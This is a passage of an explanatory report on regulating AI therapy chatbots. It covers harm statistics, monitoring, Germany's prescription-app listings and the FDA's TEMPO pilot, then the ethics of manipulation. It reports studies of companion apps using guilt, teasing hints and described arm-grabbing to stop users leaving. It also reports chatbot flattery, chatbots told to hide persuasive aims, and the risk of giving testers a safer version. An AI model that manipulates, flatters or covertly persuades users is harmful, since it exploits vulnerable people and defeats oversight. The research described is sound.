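The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some people appear in more than one row.

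These numbers don't measure how often ChatGPT causes harm. A suicidal person may open the app because they are already in crisis, and the conversation may help. The estimates also depend heavily on what OpenAI counts as a case, as the company acknowledges. For events this rare, a detector that catches most real cases will also flag many people who are fine.

OpenAI also estimated that an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer undesirable replies in sensitive conversations. Clinicians who compared it with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, of 39% to 52%, on difficult cases. The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so any score depends partly on who rated the replies. All these results concern the model's replies and do not show whether fewer users came to harm.

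Long conversations are a particular concern. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed stronger safeguards for them among the company's needed improvements. By October, the company estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. That is encouraging for a single reply, but if a patient had 20 dangerous moments and the chatbot had an independent 95% chance of handling each one correctly, the chance of at least one failure would be 64%.

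Dependence is the harm most easily mistaken for success. Moore and colleagues found that messages expressing romantic interest or friendship tended to come before much longer stretches of conversation. A product team that saw only the hours of use could mistake this for success. At the FDA's November 2025 hearing, Bradley Karlin of the federal research agency ARPA-H said health insurers fear that generative tools will promote engagement with no clinical value. To tell dependence from benefit, a maker needs to know what the hours replaced, such as sleep, work or time with friends.

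### How many users it takes

The arithmetic for missed crises also applies to harmed patients. If 100 patients use the depression chatbot and none is seriously harmed, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates of serious harm above roughly 3%. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of users, so ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 users with no serious harm.

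Serious events do happen among depressed people, so the realistic question is whether the chatbot makes them more common. For two groups of equal size with event rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual approximation for the number of people in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

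| What the maker wants to establish | Users needed |
|---|---|
| The rate is below 3% | 100, with no event |
| The rate is below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000, with no event |
| Whether the rate has doubled from 1% to 2% | 2,300 in each group |
| Whether the rate has risen from 1.0% to 1.2% | 43,000 in each group |

If the rate of harm rises from 1.0% to 1.2%, 2,000 more people are harmed among a million users. No trial of a therapy app has come near the 86,000 participants needed to detect such a rise, and few prescription products will have that many patients. Even if each of the 812 recalled units of reSET had belonged to a different patient and none had been harmed, that would have ruled out only rates above about 0.4%.

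These figures also assume that the maker hears about every event. If it hears about only one in twenty, it would need about 600,000 users with no report, rather than 30,000, to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. This is why the near-empty record on digital therapeutics is hard to interpret.

A maker can learn more from fewer patients by measuring something every patient has, such as a monthly depression score. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 6 points, about 2,300 patients in each group are enough to detect an average difference of half a point. But the average can improve even if a few patients deteriorate badly, and those who worsen most may be the ones who stop filling in the questionnaire.

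Detecting harm requires a comparison group, even with data from many patients. Suppose 1.2% of a chatbot's patients attempt suicide within a year. The chatbot may be preventing attempts if the rate among similar patients without it would have been 1.5%, but it may be causing them if that rate would have been 1.0%. Comparing patients' scores before and after they start using the chatbot is a poor substitute, since many would have improved anyway. Patients in ordinary therapy aren't a fair comparison either if the chatbot's users refused therapy.

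The maker could test updates better by releasing a new version to a randomly chosen half of its patients first and comparing the two halves for a few months. The comparison would have to last long enough for harm to develop, and patients should know that they may be receiving different versions. It could show that the new version is worse than the previous one, but not whether the chatbot is better than no chatbot.

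### What to monitor, and who should do it

The advisory committee wanted makers of the prescription chatbot to monitor four things, according to FDA's minutes:

- drift in the chatbot's performance
- how much patients use it, including signs of overuse
- adverse events, with clear ways for both patients and clinicians to report them
- "scope creep", in which the product gradually takes on uses that nobody authorised

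The list is sensible, but it leaves out the comparison group. The committee separately called for surveillance that detects deterioration in patients, and to do that a maker needs to know how patients would have done without the product. Representatives of the consultancy Healthsperien came closer to providing a comparison at the hearing when they proposed a national registry of long-term outcomes. A registry that covered several products, and patients who used none, could pool data that no single maker has.

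In its *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025), the FDA wrote that makers mostly evaluate AI devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that these methods were not built to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asked which measures companies use after release, where their data come from, what triggers a closer look, how they combine automated checks with expert review, and how they protect privacy. It particularly wanted methods already working at scale in clinical settings, but there could hardly be any for therapy chatbots because the FDA had not authorised any such chatbots.

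The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper named some options: repeating benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review samples of conversations, and watching for declining performance. Arnold & Porter notes that the FDA also asked how to divide this work among makers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies. For a chatbot that a patient uses alone at home, most of it would fall to the maker.

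The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that existing guidance already allows such a trade, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to make it. She adds that the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers. The agency's reluctance is understandable, because monitoring can replace missing evidence only if it can detect the harm and somebody will withdraw the product when it does. Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data, which would at least make the maker responsible for producing the evidence, as it should be.

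Makers are not well placed to judge their own products. At the hearing, the MIT team that tests models with simulated patients called traditional monitoring inadequate for tools that update constantly. The team asked for outside access through a test interface open to researchers, clinicians and patients, who would also help design safety benchmarks. Outsiders could then run a test like DelusionEval on the version patients are using, even every week. With such access, they might have noticed within hours when GPT-4o suddenly began flattering users in April 2025.

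Test access also has weaknesses. A company could recognise the testers' traffic and give them a more careful version, so an auditor would need to confirm that testers and patients get the same software. Attackers could use the interface to search for ways around the safeguards. Outsiders also couldn't learn how six months of conversation affects a patient just by talking to the model. They would need data on outcomes, which are more sensitive.

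Independent oversight also matters because authorisation can discourage scrutiny. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen warned that companies might use the FDA's decision to avoid responsibility when injured patients seek redress. Venable's *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025) reports that the committee shared this concern, especially for products that have changed since the FDA reviewed them. The paper also lists as unresolved whom a maker must notify when a device does not work as intended.

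### The cost in privacy and staff

The surest way to catch a missed crisis is for a trained person to read every message, as Therabot's staff did in its trial. This is hardly possible at scale. If 50,000 patients each send 20 messages a day, that makes a million messages. A reviewer who reads ten a minute for seven hours gets through 4,200, so the company would need about 240 reviewers on duty every day.

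Software can narrow the search, but its usefulness depends on how common crises are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of people in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On a general chatbot where 0.15% of users are in crisis, about seven in eight flags would be false. On a depression chatbot where 10% of patients are in crisis, about one in eleven would be false. Human follow-up is therefore more practical for a prescription product than for ChatGPT. Reviewers won't see the crises that the detector misses unless they also read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

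Someone then has to respond to the alerts, but Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the committee that clinicians often ignore frequent ones. Another committee member asked how to stop companies from meeting a human-oversight rule with too few people. Chase Chick of Gray Sky AI, whose app brings in licensed counsellors, answered that regulations should require enough professionals for the number of users. Such a requirement would raise the price of a product that appeals mainly because it is cheap.

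Reading conversations also intrudes on patients' privacy. Patients tell therapy chatbots about affairs, crimes and illnesses they have told nobody else about, and some will say less if they know a stranger may read it. The most candid patients may be the first to hold back, which would make both treatment and monitoring less effective. A short monthly questionnaire about sleep, mood and friends would reveal much less private information, and it would probably be more informative than transcripts about slow harms such as dependence. Reading full transcripts makes most sense for flagged crises and for a small sample that patients have agreed to share.

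### When the maker closes

All of these arrangements depend on the company still existing. Pear Therapeutics, which made reSET and Somryst, filed for bankruptcy in April 2023. PursueCare bought reSET, and Nox Health bought Somryst. The FDA closed the reSET recall that June. In September it changed Somryst's product code and sent the notice, FDA's *K191716* (2023), to Pear's chief medical officer at Pear's old address. This was a routine update to an old decision letter and probably did no harm, but a safety warning sent the same way might have reached nobody.

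Pear's patients at least had prescribers. When Woebot Health shut down its therapy chatbot at the end of June 2025, some of the people who relied on it may have had no one else to turn to. Suddenly losing a chatbot may itself cause harm, particularly to the patients who were most attached to it, but once an app closes, nobody is left to ask its former users how they are.

When a company fails, a buyer may want its chat records along with the product. Those records could help researchers find out whom the product harmed, but they are intimate, and people shared them with the original company, not the buyer.

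A regulator could deal with some of this when it authorises a therapy chatbot, by requiring the maker to name a successor for incident reports, set aside money for a few months of support and follow-up, and arrange for safety data to go to an independent body if the company fails. Transcripts would be deleted unless patients agreed otherwise. Small companies would find the reserve expensive, but they are also the most likely to close, and their patients would otherwise depend on the highest bidder.

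## Use by patients while evidence is still being gathered

Pear's apps had been through clinical trials when the company failed. Some regulators let patients use digital treatments before such trials are complete. Germany has done so since 2020, and in the summer of 2026 the FDA admitted the first four products to an American pilot, including an AI voice that delivers therapy by telephone.

Provisional access means permission to offer a product to patients while its maker is still gathering evidence that it helps them. The table compares provisional access with the other ways a digital treatment can reach people.

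| Route | Who can use the product | What the maker shows first | What the maker owes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial | People who meet the criteria and agree to take part in research | Enough to justify an experiment | The trial's results |
| Provisional access | Ordinary patients within a set programme | Adequate safety and some reason to expect a benefit | Proof of benefit, usually by a deadline |
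| Full authorisation | Anyone the label covers | Safety and effectiveness | Incident reports and sometimes follow-up studies |
| Unregulated launch | Anyone | Nothing that a device regulator checks | Nothing under device law |

Patients in a trial know they are taking part in research, and an ethics board has normally reviewed the study. A patient whose doctor offers an app under provisional access has come for treatment, and may reasonably take the offer as a sign that the app works. There may be no comparison group to show whether it does, unless the regulator requires one.

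### Germany's prescription apps

Germans call their prescription apps DiGA (*Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen*, or digital health applications). A doctor or psychotherapist can prescribe one, or a patient with a suitable diagnosis can ask their insurer for one. About 73 million people are entitled to them, according to BfArM, the federal agency for drugs and medical devices.

The apps are already legal medical devices under European law, and BfArM decides whether statutory insurers have to pay for them. According to the yearly report to parliament by GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the insurers' national association, BfArM has three months to examine an app's data protection, technical quality, ease of use and "positive care effect". That effect can be a medical benefit, such as milder symptoms, or an improvement in care that matters to patients, such as coping better with an illness in daily life.

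A maker that can't yet prove its app's benefit can apply for a trial listing if the app is in one of the lower risk classes. It then has 12 months to prove the benefit, or 24 at most. If it fails, BfArM is supposed to remove the app. Makers of class IIb apps have to prove the benefit before listing. A standalone therapy chatbot could well be put in too high a class for a trial listing.

By the end of 2025, the directory had taken in 74 apps:

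| How the app entered, and what became of it | Apps |
|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 |
| On trial, later permanent | 34 |
| On trial, still unproven | 10 |
| On trial, removed | 16 |

Of the 50 trial listings that had ended, 34 became permanent. One in five of those 34 apps lost part of its original scope in the process. According to the insurers, the other 16 apps left the list because they could not show a benefit.

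The share of trial listings that become permanent may be falling. *Provisional Listing of Digital Healthcare Applications Digas Improves Patients' Access to Healthcare* counted 38 finished trial listings up to February 2025, of which 74% became permanent. If the study and the insurers count in the same way, another 12 ended in the rest of that year, and six of those ended in removal, though 12 is a small number. New apps keep arriving, and the consultancy MTRC counted 61 in the directory in February 2026.

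Insurers object most to the price. A maker can charge what it likes in the first year, and so far prices have ranged from €119 to €2,077.40. The average is now €544, while the average negotiated price is €227 for three months of use. A negotiated price applies from the 13th month, but the two sides can't negotiate until the trial listing ends, so insurers keep paying the maker's price and claim the difference back later. They estimate that they have advanced €63 million this way since 2020, on top of €56 million that they paid above negotiated prices in the first year and can't reclaim.

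GKV-Spitzenverband, which represents the health insurers, wants to abolish trial listings. BVMed, which represents medical technology companies, calls the insurers' conclusions one-sided and wants to discuss whether some requirements are opaque or very high. The insurers have an obvious interest in paying less, but their complaint about price is separate from whether trial listings produce evidence. SVDGV, the app makers' association, has a good answer to that second question. Its *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026) cites an analysis which found that makers had submitted randomised trials for all the permanently listed apps.

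### Conditional use in Britain and the Pre-Cert pilot

Britain has tried a looser version. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments, uses "early value assessment" for technologies that might meet an unmet need but have gaps in their evidence. In 2023 it conditionally recommended several digital therapies for adults with depression or anxiety disorders. Patients would use them with a therapist's support in NHS talking therapy services, while the companies organised and paid for studies to fill the gaps. NICE planned to revisit its advice once it had the results.

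This kind of recommendation does not oblige the NHS to pay, so a British company has less to gain from it than a German company does from a trial listing. The British company also has less income to fund a study.

The FDA's first attempt in this area, the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, focused on companies rather than individual products. It began in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple, Samsung and Pear Therapeutics. The FDA planned to assess how well a company develops and monitors its software, then give trusted companies a lighter review before release and watch their products closely afterwards. It ended the pilot in 2022, concluding that it could not put the approach into practice under its existing legal powers. Pear's later bankruptcy shows another weakness of the approach, which is that a company that makes good software may not survive to monitor it.

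### TEMPO and Medicare's ACCESS programme

The FDA's new pilot, TEMPO, avoids that legal obstacle because the agency leaves the requirements in place and chooses not to enforce them. The founding notice, FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), ties the pilot to ACCESS, a payment programme within Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

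Under ACCESS, Medicare makes recurring payments for managing a patient's chronic condition, and these depend on measurable results. The agency that runs Medicare can expel organisations that miss its standards for quality, safety or outcomes, and it will publish each organisation's outcomes, adjusted for how ill its patients are. ACCESS began in July 2026 and is due to run for ten years. *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions* (Landi, 2026) reported in September that officials were already expanding it.

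A device for this kind of care would normally need FDA authorisation. A maker in the pilot can ask the FDA not to enforce that requirement, or the rules on investigational devices, which govern testing unauthorised devices on patients. It can also ask for relief from the FDA's rules on informed consent and ethics board review. The FDA decides case by case, whereas makers of low-risk wellness apps judge for themselves whether the FDA's enforcement discretion covers them.

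Patients still have some protection. According to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, organisations in ACCESS must obtain their "enhanced consent" before using a pilot device. But if the FDA waives ethics board review, its own review of the manufacturer's risk plan has to take its place.

The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a page of answers for applicants, says the waivers apply only to care within ACCESS. A maker would still need authorisation to sell the same app for the same purpose elsewhere. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten American-based makers in each of four clinical areas: early metabolic and heart risks such as high blood pressure, established conditions such as diabetes and kidney disease, chronic muscle and joint pain, and depression or anxiety. The device must not pose a potentially serious risk. Patients must also use it alongside outpatient treatment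 that a clinician supervises, which rules out the FDA's hypothetical depression chatbot because it works alone.

The FDA lists the information that it would find helpful from candidates, including:

- data indicating that the device is adequately safe, works as designed and could plausibly benefit patients
- a plan for limiting risks and for collecting, analysing and reporting data from actual use
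- performance goals for patients' outcomes, with a statistical plan
- a date for filing a marketing application
- interim reports, for example every six months, on adverse events, new risks and progress

The FDA expects makers to share their data and eventually apply for authorisation, but it does not guarantee approval and may ask for more evidence. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* points out that the agency has not fixed how much evidence a maker needs to enter the programme or how long the waivers last. The agency can narrow or withdraw the waivers if safety problems arise or a maker misses its milestones.

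### The first therapy products in the pilot

FDA (2026) named the first participant, the glucose monitor company Dexcom, on July 22. By August 21 there were three more: Cadence, which makes software for managing blood pressure drugs, and Limbic and SonderMind, which treat depression and anxiety.

SonderMind's product is the more conventional. *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, describes it as a smartphone app for adults aged 22 and over with moderate depression or anxiety, to use alongside therapy or medication. MedTech Dive adds that it is not for people with suicidality, manic episodes, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. It broadly resembles Rejoyn, which had to complete a randomised trial before release.

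Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes Limbic's Unpacked, in which an AI voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients with clinically significant depression or anxiety. The therapy takes place in scheduled 20-minute telephone calls, which patients can take on a landline. Clinicians review each patient's progress and what was said in the sessions, receive safety alerts in real time, and can adjust the treatment or take over. They work for a medical group that Limbic set up to bill Medicare.

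Patients can't use Unpacked if they have suicidal thoughts, a psychotic disorder, dementia or an eating disorder, or if they are over 80 and show signs of frailty, according to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026). They must also speak English.

FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether devices in the pilot are effective for the uses in question. A reasonable expectation of benefit is a much lower standard. Innolitics therefore reads too much into Limbic's selection when it infers that the FDA found the clinical evidence sufficient to put Unpacked on the market.

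The best public evidence for Unpacked is a study in *Nature Medicine*, which Innolitics describes in detail. The researchers randomly assigned 227 people with concerns such as low mood or worry to a single live session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model, or the same model inside Limbic's software. That software screens each message for risk, decides what the model should do next, and checks the reply before the patient receives it. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing which of the three had led the session. Limbic's version averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of therapists' competence, compared with 3.2 for the model alone, and also scored higher than the human therapists.

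This is impressive, and better than most of what therapy chatbots offer. But the study measured how experts judged the quality of one session. It did not follow participants to see whether they recovered, and it excluded people who reported a risk of self-harm.

By early September 2026, the pilot had filled four of its roughly 40 places. If the FDA requires reports every six months, as in its own example, the first ones on Unpacked and SonderMind's app will be due around February 2027. The FDA did not commit to publishing them in the pilot's founding notice. Medicare will publish outcomes by organisation, but each organisation may treat patients in several ways, so the results may not isolate the effect of a device.

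### Trading certainty before release for monitoring afterwards

Under TEMPO, a manufacturer provides less evidence before release and does more monitoring afterwards, an exchange the FDA suggested in its August 2026 discussion paper. Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on four assumptions: that monitoring will detect harm, that the harm can be reversed, that somebody will act on the data, and that early access will benefit patients in the meantime.

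Germany's rules seem more likely than TEMPO's to reveal that a product doesn't help patients. During an app's trial period in Germany, its maker has to prove the app's benefit, which in practice has meant a study with a comparison group. TEMPO's notice calls for performance goals, which a maker can meet without a comparison group. In the Therabot trial, people on the waiting list improved by 4.22 points on the depression scale in eight weeks, so a product with no effect would have met a goal of four points.

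Neither scheme is well placed to find rare harms, because finding them takes far more patients than a pilot is likely to have. More routine data may not help much either. Germany is introducing regular reports on how long and how often patients use each app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their health. Covington's *Germany changes rules for digital health applications* (2026) explains that BfArM will publish usage figures once a maker reports on at least 200 users in a quarter. Insurers and makers both expect to learn nothing useful from the new system. They may be too pessimistic about the health ratings, but the usage figures are ambiguous because heavy use could mean benefit or dependence.

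For Unpacked, the more urgent question is whether the software detects when a patient is in danger. Innolitics reports that Limbic's risk detector scored 0.69 on F1, a measure that combines the share of dangerous messages a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A detector with that score could catch every dangerous message while nearly half its alarms are false, or it could raise no false alarms and miss 47% of dangerous messages. The published score doesn't distinguish between these cases, which would be very different for patients. Clinicians also review the sessions, but may do so only after the call has ended.

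One advantage of software over an implant is that its maker can partly reverse harm by switching it off, which takes minutes. But switching it off can't restore the months that a depressed patient spent on an app that didn't work, or undo a suicide. TEMPO sensibly excludes people at high risk and requires a clinician who can step in. The exclusions help less as treatment goes on, because a patient who had no suicidal thoughts at the first call may develop them by the tenth.

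Even the money can be hard to recover, because some German makers have become insolvent while owing refunds. The insurers regard this as a growing risk.

Germany's 16 removals are good evidence that regulators act on bad results. The law sets a deadline for proving benefit, and an app that misses it is supposed to be removed, so BfArM does not have to prove that the app is harmful. But lawsuits have kept some apps listed on a trial basis beyond 24 months, and a few returned to the directory after removal. In both situations, insurers had to pay the makers' prices without proof of benefit.

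TEMPO has no fixed end date, so more depends on the FDA's willingness to act. By the time results arrive, Medicare patients may depend on the product and its maker may have built a business on it. A waiver that expired on a set date unless the maker had filed its application would rightly put the burden on the maker.

ACCESS pays for results, so Limbic earns more if patients get better. That is a better incentive than payment for hours of use, but it also gives Limbic a reason to overstate improvement, and Limbic makes the device, employs the supervising clinicians and collects the data. The results would be much easier to trust if an independent interviewer scored a sample of patients.

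The benefit of early access depends on how many of the products work. Let *p* be the share that do, *b* the average gain for a patient who uses one of them, and *h* the average loss for a patient who uses one that doesn't, through side effects or delay in getting other help. If patients are spread evenly across products, early access does more good than harm when:

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *h*

At Germany's overall success rate of 68%, the condition holds if the loss is less than about 2.1 times the gain. At the 50% rate of the latest 12 decisions, the loss must be less than the gain. If only 30% of AI therapy products worked, it would have to be less than 0.43 times the gain. Nobody knows what share of AI therapy products work. The German figures come mostly from apps with fixed content, and they are rough even for those, because an app can fail its trial and still help some people.

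### The objections and the case from unmet need

The objections that Michael Abrams and Diana Zuckerman raised at the November 2025 hearing also apply to TEMPO, the pilot the FDA announced a month later. Abrams's complaint about approving first and investigating later fits rather well, although the FDA has not approved anything in this case. TEMPO does not require the rigorous trials that both of them wanted, either before or after release. Zuckerman's doubts about an understaffed agency are also relevant, because a full pilot of 40 makers reporting twice a year would produce 80 reports a year, on 40 products that each have their own conditions.

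Supporters answer that the usual process keeps useful software from patients. An expert quoted in Healthcare Brew's *New year, new digital therapeutics pilot* (2026) said that FDA clearance is "just not built for software" and puts companies off. She sees TEMPO as a possible middle ground between clearance and going straight to the app stores. Her point about incentives is fair, and a company in TEMPO at least has to report adverse events and accept supervision, which a company selling a similar chatbot as a wellness product does not have to do.

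There is also a need for more therapy. In Limbic's announcement, carried by City AM, chief executive Ross Harper argues that the shortage of therapists is especially hard on older adults, who are under-represented among people in psychotherapy. Unpacked needs no smartphone or internet connection, and Limbic is waiving patients' share of the cost. Someone who would otherwise get no therapy loses less if an app fails than someone who gave up a place with a therapist to use it.

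But unmet need is a reason to find out quickly what works, because an ineffective treatment doesn't meet the need. The exclusions also mean that many of the people in greatest difficulty can't use Unpacked. Harper expects AI to let each clinician support far more patients, which could ease the shortage but could also leave too little supervision to protect anyone.

Most of this disagreement would matter less if TEMPO included a comparison group, which it could add without much delay. A service that can't take every eligible patient at once could assign the first places by lottery and measure everyone's symptoms while the rest wait. If changes in depression scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, about 140 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point benefit. A waiting list is a weak comparison, but it would identify a product that does nothing. The FDA could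 also compare pilot patients with similar people whom other ACCESS organisations treat without the device, since Medicare also ties payment for their care to measured outcomes.

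## Treatment, persuasion and manipulation

A comparison group can show that a product changes its users, but not whether it does so in an acceptable way. Suppose the depression chatbot is meant to get a patient to walk every morning. Any of three approaches might work. The chatbot could explain that exercise tends to lift mood and leave the decision to the patient. It could make the walk part of an agreed course of therapy, with a plan and a weekly review. Or it could say that it will feel hurt if the patient stays in bed.

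The explanation is persuasion, which Simon (2026) describes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. The agreed plan is treatment, meaning an intervention that aims to relieve a medical condition, follows medical standards and has the patient's consent. The appeal to guilt is manipulation, which is much harder to define.

Treatment, persuasion and manipulation overlap because treatment is defined by its purpose and setting, while the other two are defined by their method. Much of cognitive behavioural therapy is persuasion, and a therapist can manipulate a patient. A regulator that has classified a product as a treatment therefore still doesn't know how it influences people.

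### What makes influence manipulative

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what its forms have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sets out the main accounts.

One account is that manipulation bypasses reason. This fits subliminal advertising as popularly imagined. Taken literally, though, it excludes most everyday manipulation, because the target of a guilt trip still thinks about what to do. If any non-rational influence counts as bypassing reason, the account is too broad, since it includes graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for a job interview.

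Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily notice. Their definition covers an app that secretly tests messages to find which ones keep people online. It does not easily cover nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are usually obvious to the target. Some philosophers include those cases by treating manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Others describe manipulation as trickery that leads someone into a false belief or an unwarranted emotion.

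Michael Klenk describes manipulation as a form of negligence, in which someone chooses a method of influence without caring whether it reveals any reason for the target to think, feel or act as the manipulator wants. This definition covers both open and hidden influence, and it fits software well. The company in the earlier example, which rewards an algorithm for opened messages, has built a system that operates without regard to the reasons it gives people. A manipulator can still care about the target's interests, as a devoted parent does who lies to make a child study without caring whether the lie gives the child a good reason to.

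Manipulation can even benefit its target. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man manipulates a friend to stop her from going back to an abusive partner. He may be right to do it, but it would have been better to help her without manipulating her, so harm can't be the only thing wrong with manipulation.

Shlomo Cohen argues that no definition of manipulation fits every case and that no sharp line separates it from other kinds of influence. But Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough for a law if it identifies the forms worth regulating, and Anne Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence people object to. Consent, openness and a shared goal seem the most useful features to check in software that acts on the mind.

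Openness addresses the worry about hidden influence. Consent can sometimes make up for a lack of openness, as when people in a trial agree not to know whether they have the real app. But medical ethicists widely hold that manipulated consent is invalid, so a chatbot can't manipulate a patient into agreeing and then rely on the agreement. When the patient shares the goal, the influence serves the patient's own purpose. A shared goal doesn't rule out manipulation by itself, because a therapist can lie to a patient to bring about a recovery they both want.

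### A therapy chatbot that hides its technique

The accounts give different answers on four hard cases.

| Case | Does it bypass reason? | Is it hidden? | Is it careless about reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A therapy chatbot conceals a technique that works less well once named | Partly | Yes, unless the patient can easily find out | Not if the technique helps the patient see things accurately |
| A companion discourages a user from leaving | Partly | No | Yes |
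| A tutor flatters a pupil into practising | Partly | The pupil hears the praise but not its purpose | Yes, if the praise is untrue |
| A chatbot covertly argues for a view that it judges good for the user | No, it offers arguments | Yes | Only if it ignores whether the arguments are sound |

Suppose the depression chatbot keeps steering conversations back to small things that went well, and that this helps less if the patient knows about it. The patient could agree at the start to have some exercises explained only afterwards, and the chatbot could answer honestly whenever asked what it is doing. The patient could then easily find out, so the influence would no longer be hidden in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's sense.

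The maker should also have to show that naming the technique weakens it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy and was instructed to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no disclosure, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal, and their support rose by only 6.3 points. They also rated the chatbot about five points colder, which could matter in therapy, where patients need a good working relationship with whoever treats them.

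*Just the Facts* (2026) seems to conflict with that result. An AI argued against participants' conspiracy beliefs, and telling them beforehand that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. The best estimate was that the warning reduced the effect by 1.8 points, but the data are compatible with a reduction of about six, more than half of the total effect of roughly 11 points. The two studies may therefore disagree less than they appear to. Their results may also differ because people react worse to learning that a campaign told its chatbot to hide something than to a plain warning.

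A therapy company could run the same kind of comparison by explaining the technique to a randomly chosen half of its patients. If that half recovered nearly as well as the other, the company would have no good reason to keep the technique secret.

### Companions that discourage goodbyes

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. Five of the apps used emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving in 37.4% of their replies overall, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies made the user feel guilty, some hinted at a secret, and some described physically stopping the user. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, never used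 these tactics, so companies can evidently build companion apps without them.

The researchers then tried such replies on 1,161 American adults, who had each talked with an experimental companion for 15 minutes. After saying goodbye, participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
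| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user didn't answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained why people stayed after the hint, while anger led people to send more messages after all the manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that people had continued. About three-quarters of those people repeated that they wanted to leave, and more than two-fifths answered politely, as if to avoid hurting the software's feelings.

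This influence isn't hidden, so the hidden-influence account doesn't count it as manipulation. Klenk's account does, because "I need you" gives the user no reason to stay unless the software actually needs them. The extra minute or so is trivial in itself. But the experiment lasted only one session with a companion that was new to participants, so it can't show how such replies affect someone who has confided in the same companion for a year.

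The most effective tactic also provoked little resistance. Only 4% of the people who kept talking after the hint reacted negatively, compared with a third of those whose companion had "grabbed" them. In a later experiment, needy and coercive replies most increased people's desire to quit the app or criticise it. A regulator that relied on complaints would therefore mostly hear about the clumsier tactics.

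Whether a reply is manipulative depends on the reason for it as well as its wording. If a suicidal patient says goodbye, a therapy chatbot should try to keep them talking, and "before you go, there is one more thing" might be a good way to do it. The reason for the reply is then the patient's safety, and the chatbot can explain that reason.

### Flattery and covert argument

A tutor may get an extra hour of practice out of an average pupil by telling them they have a rare gift for algebra. On the trickery account this is manipulation, even if the pupil's marks improve. The pupil may also choose the wrong course because of the compliment, or stop believing praise altogether. Saying "You solved four more problems than last week" could work just as well and gives the pupil a true reason to continue. An honest alternative is nearly always available, so a tutoring company has little excuse for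 false praise. Wanting the pupil to pass the exam helps the company's case somewhat if the pupil wants this too, but less if only the parents do.

The fourth case is a chatbot that secretly argues for something it judges good for the user, such as that a patient on sick leave should return to work. Its arguments may be sound, but the patient takes them for neutral advice and so has less reason to question them. If the chatbot openly said "I think you should go back, and here is why", it would be persuading the patient.

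*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment on covert argument, though on politics. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

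Besides secrecy, the groups differed in how the policy came up. The open conversation was about the policy, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise, which may rarely happen with an economic policy. A therapy chatbot talks about the patient's life every day, so it would have far more opportunities to influence the patient. The result is reassuring about elections, but much less so about a patient deciding whether to go back to work or leave a partner.

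### Models that learn to manipulate

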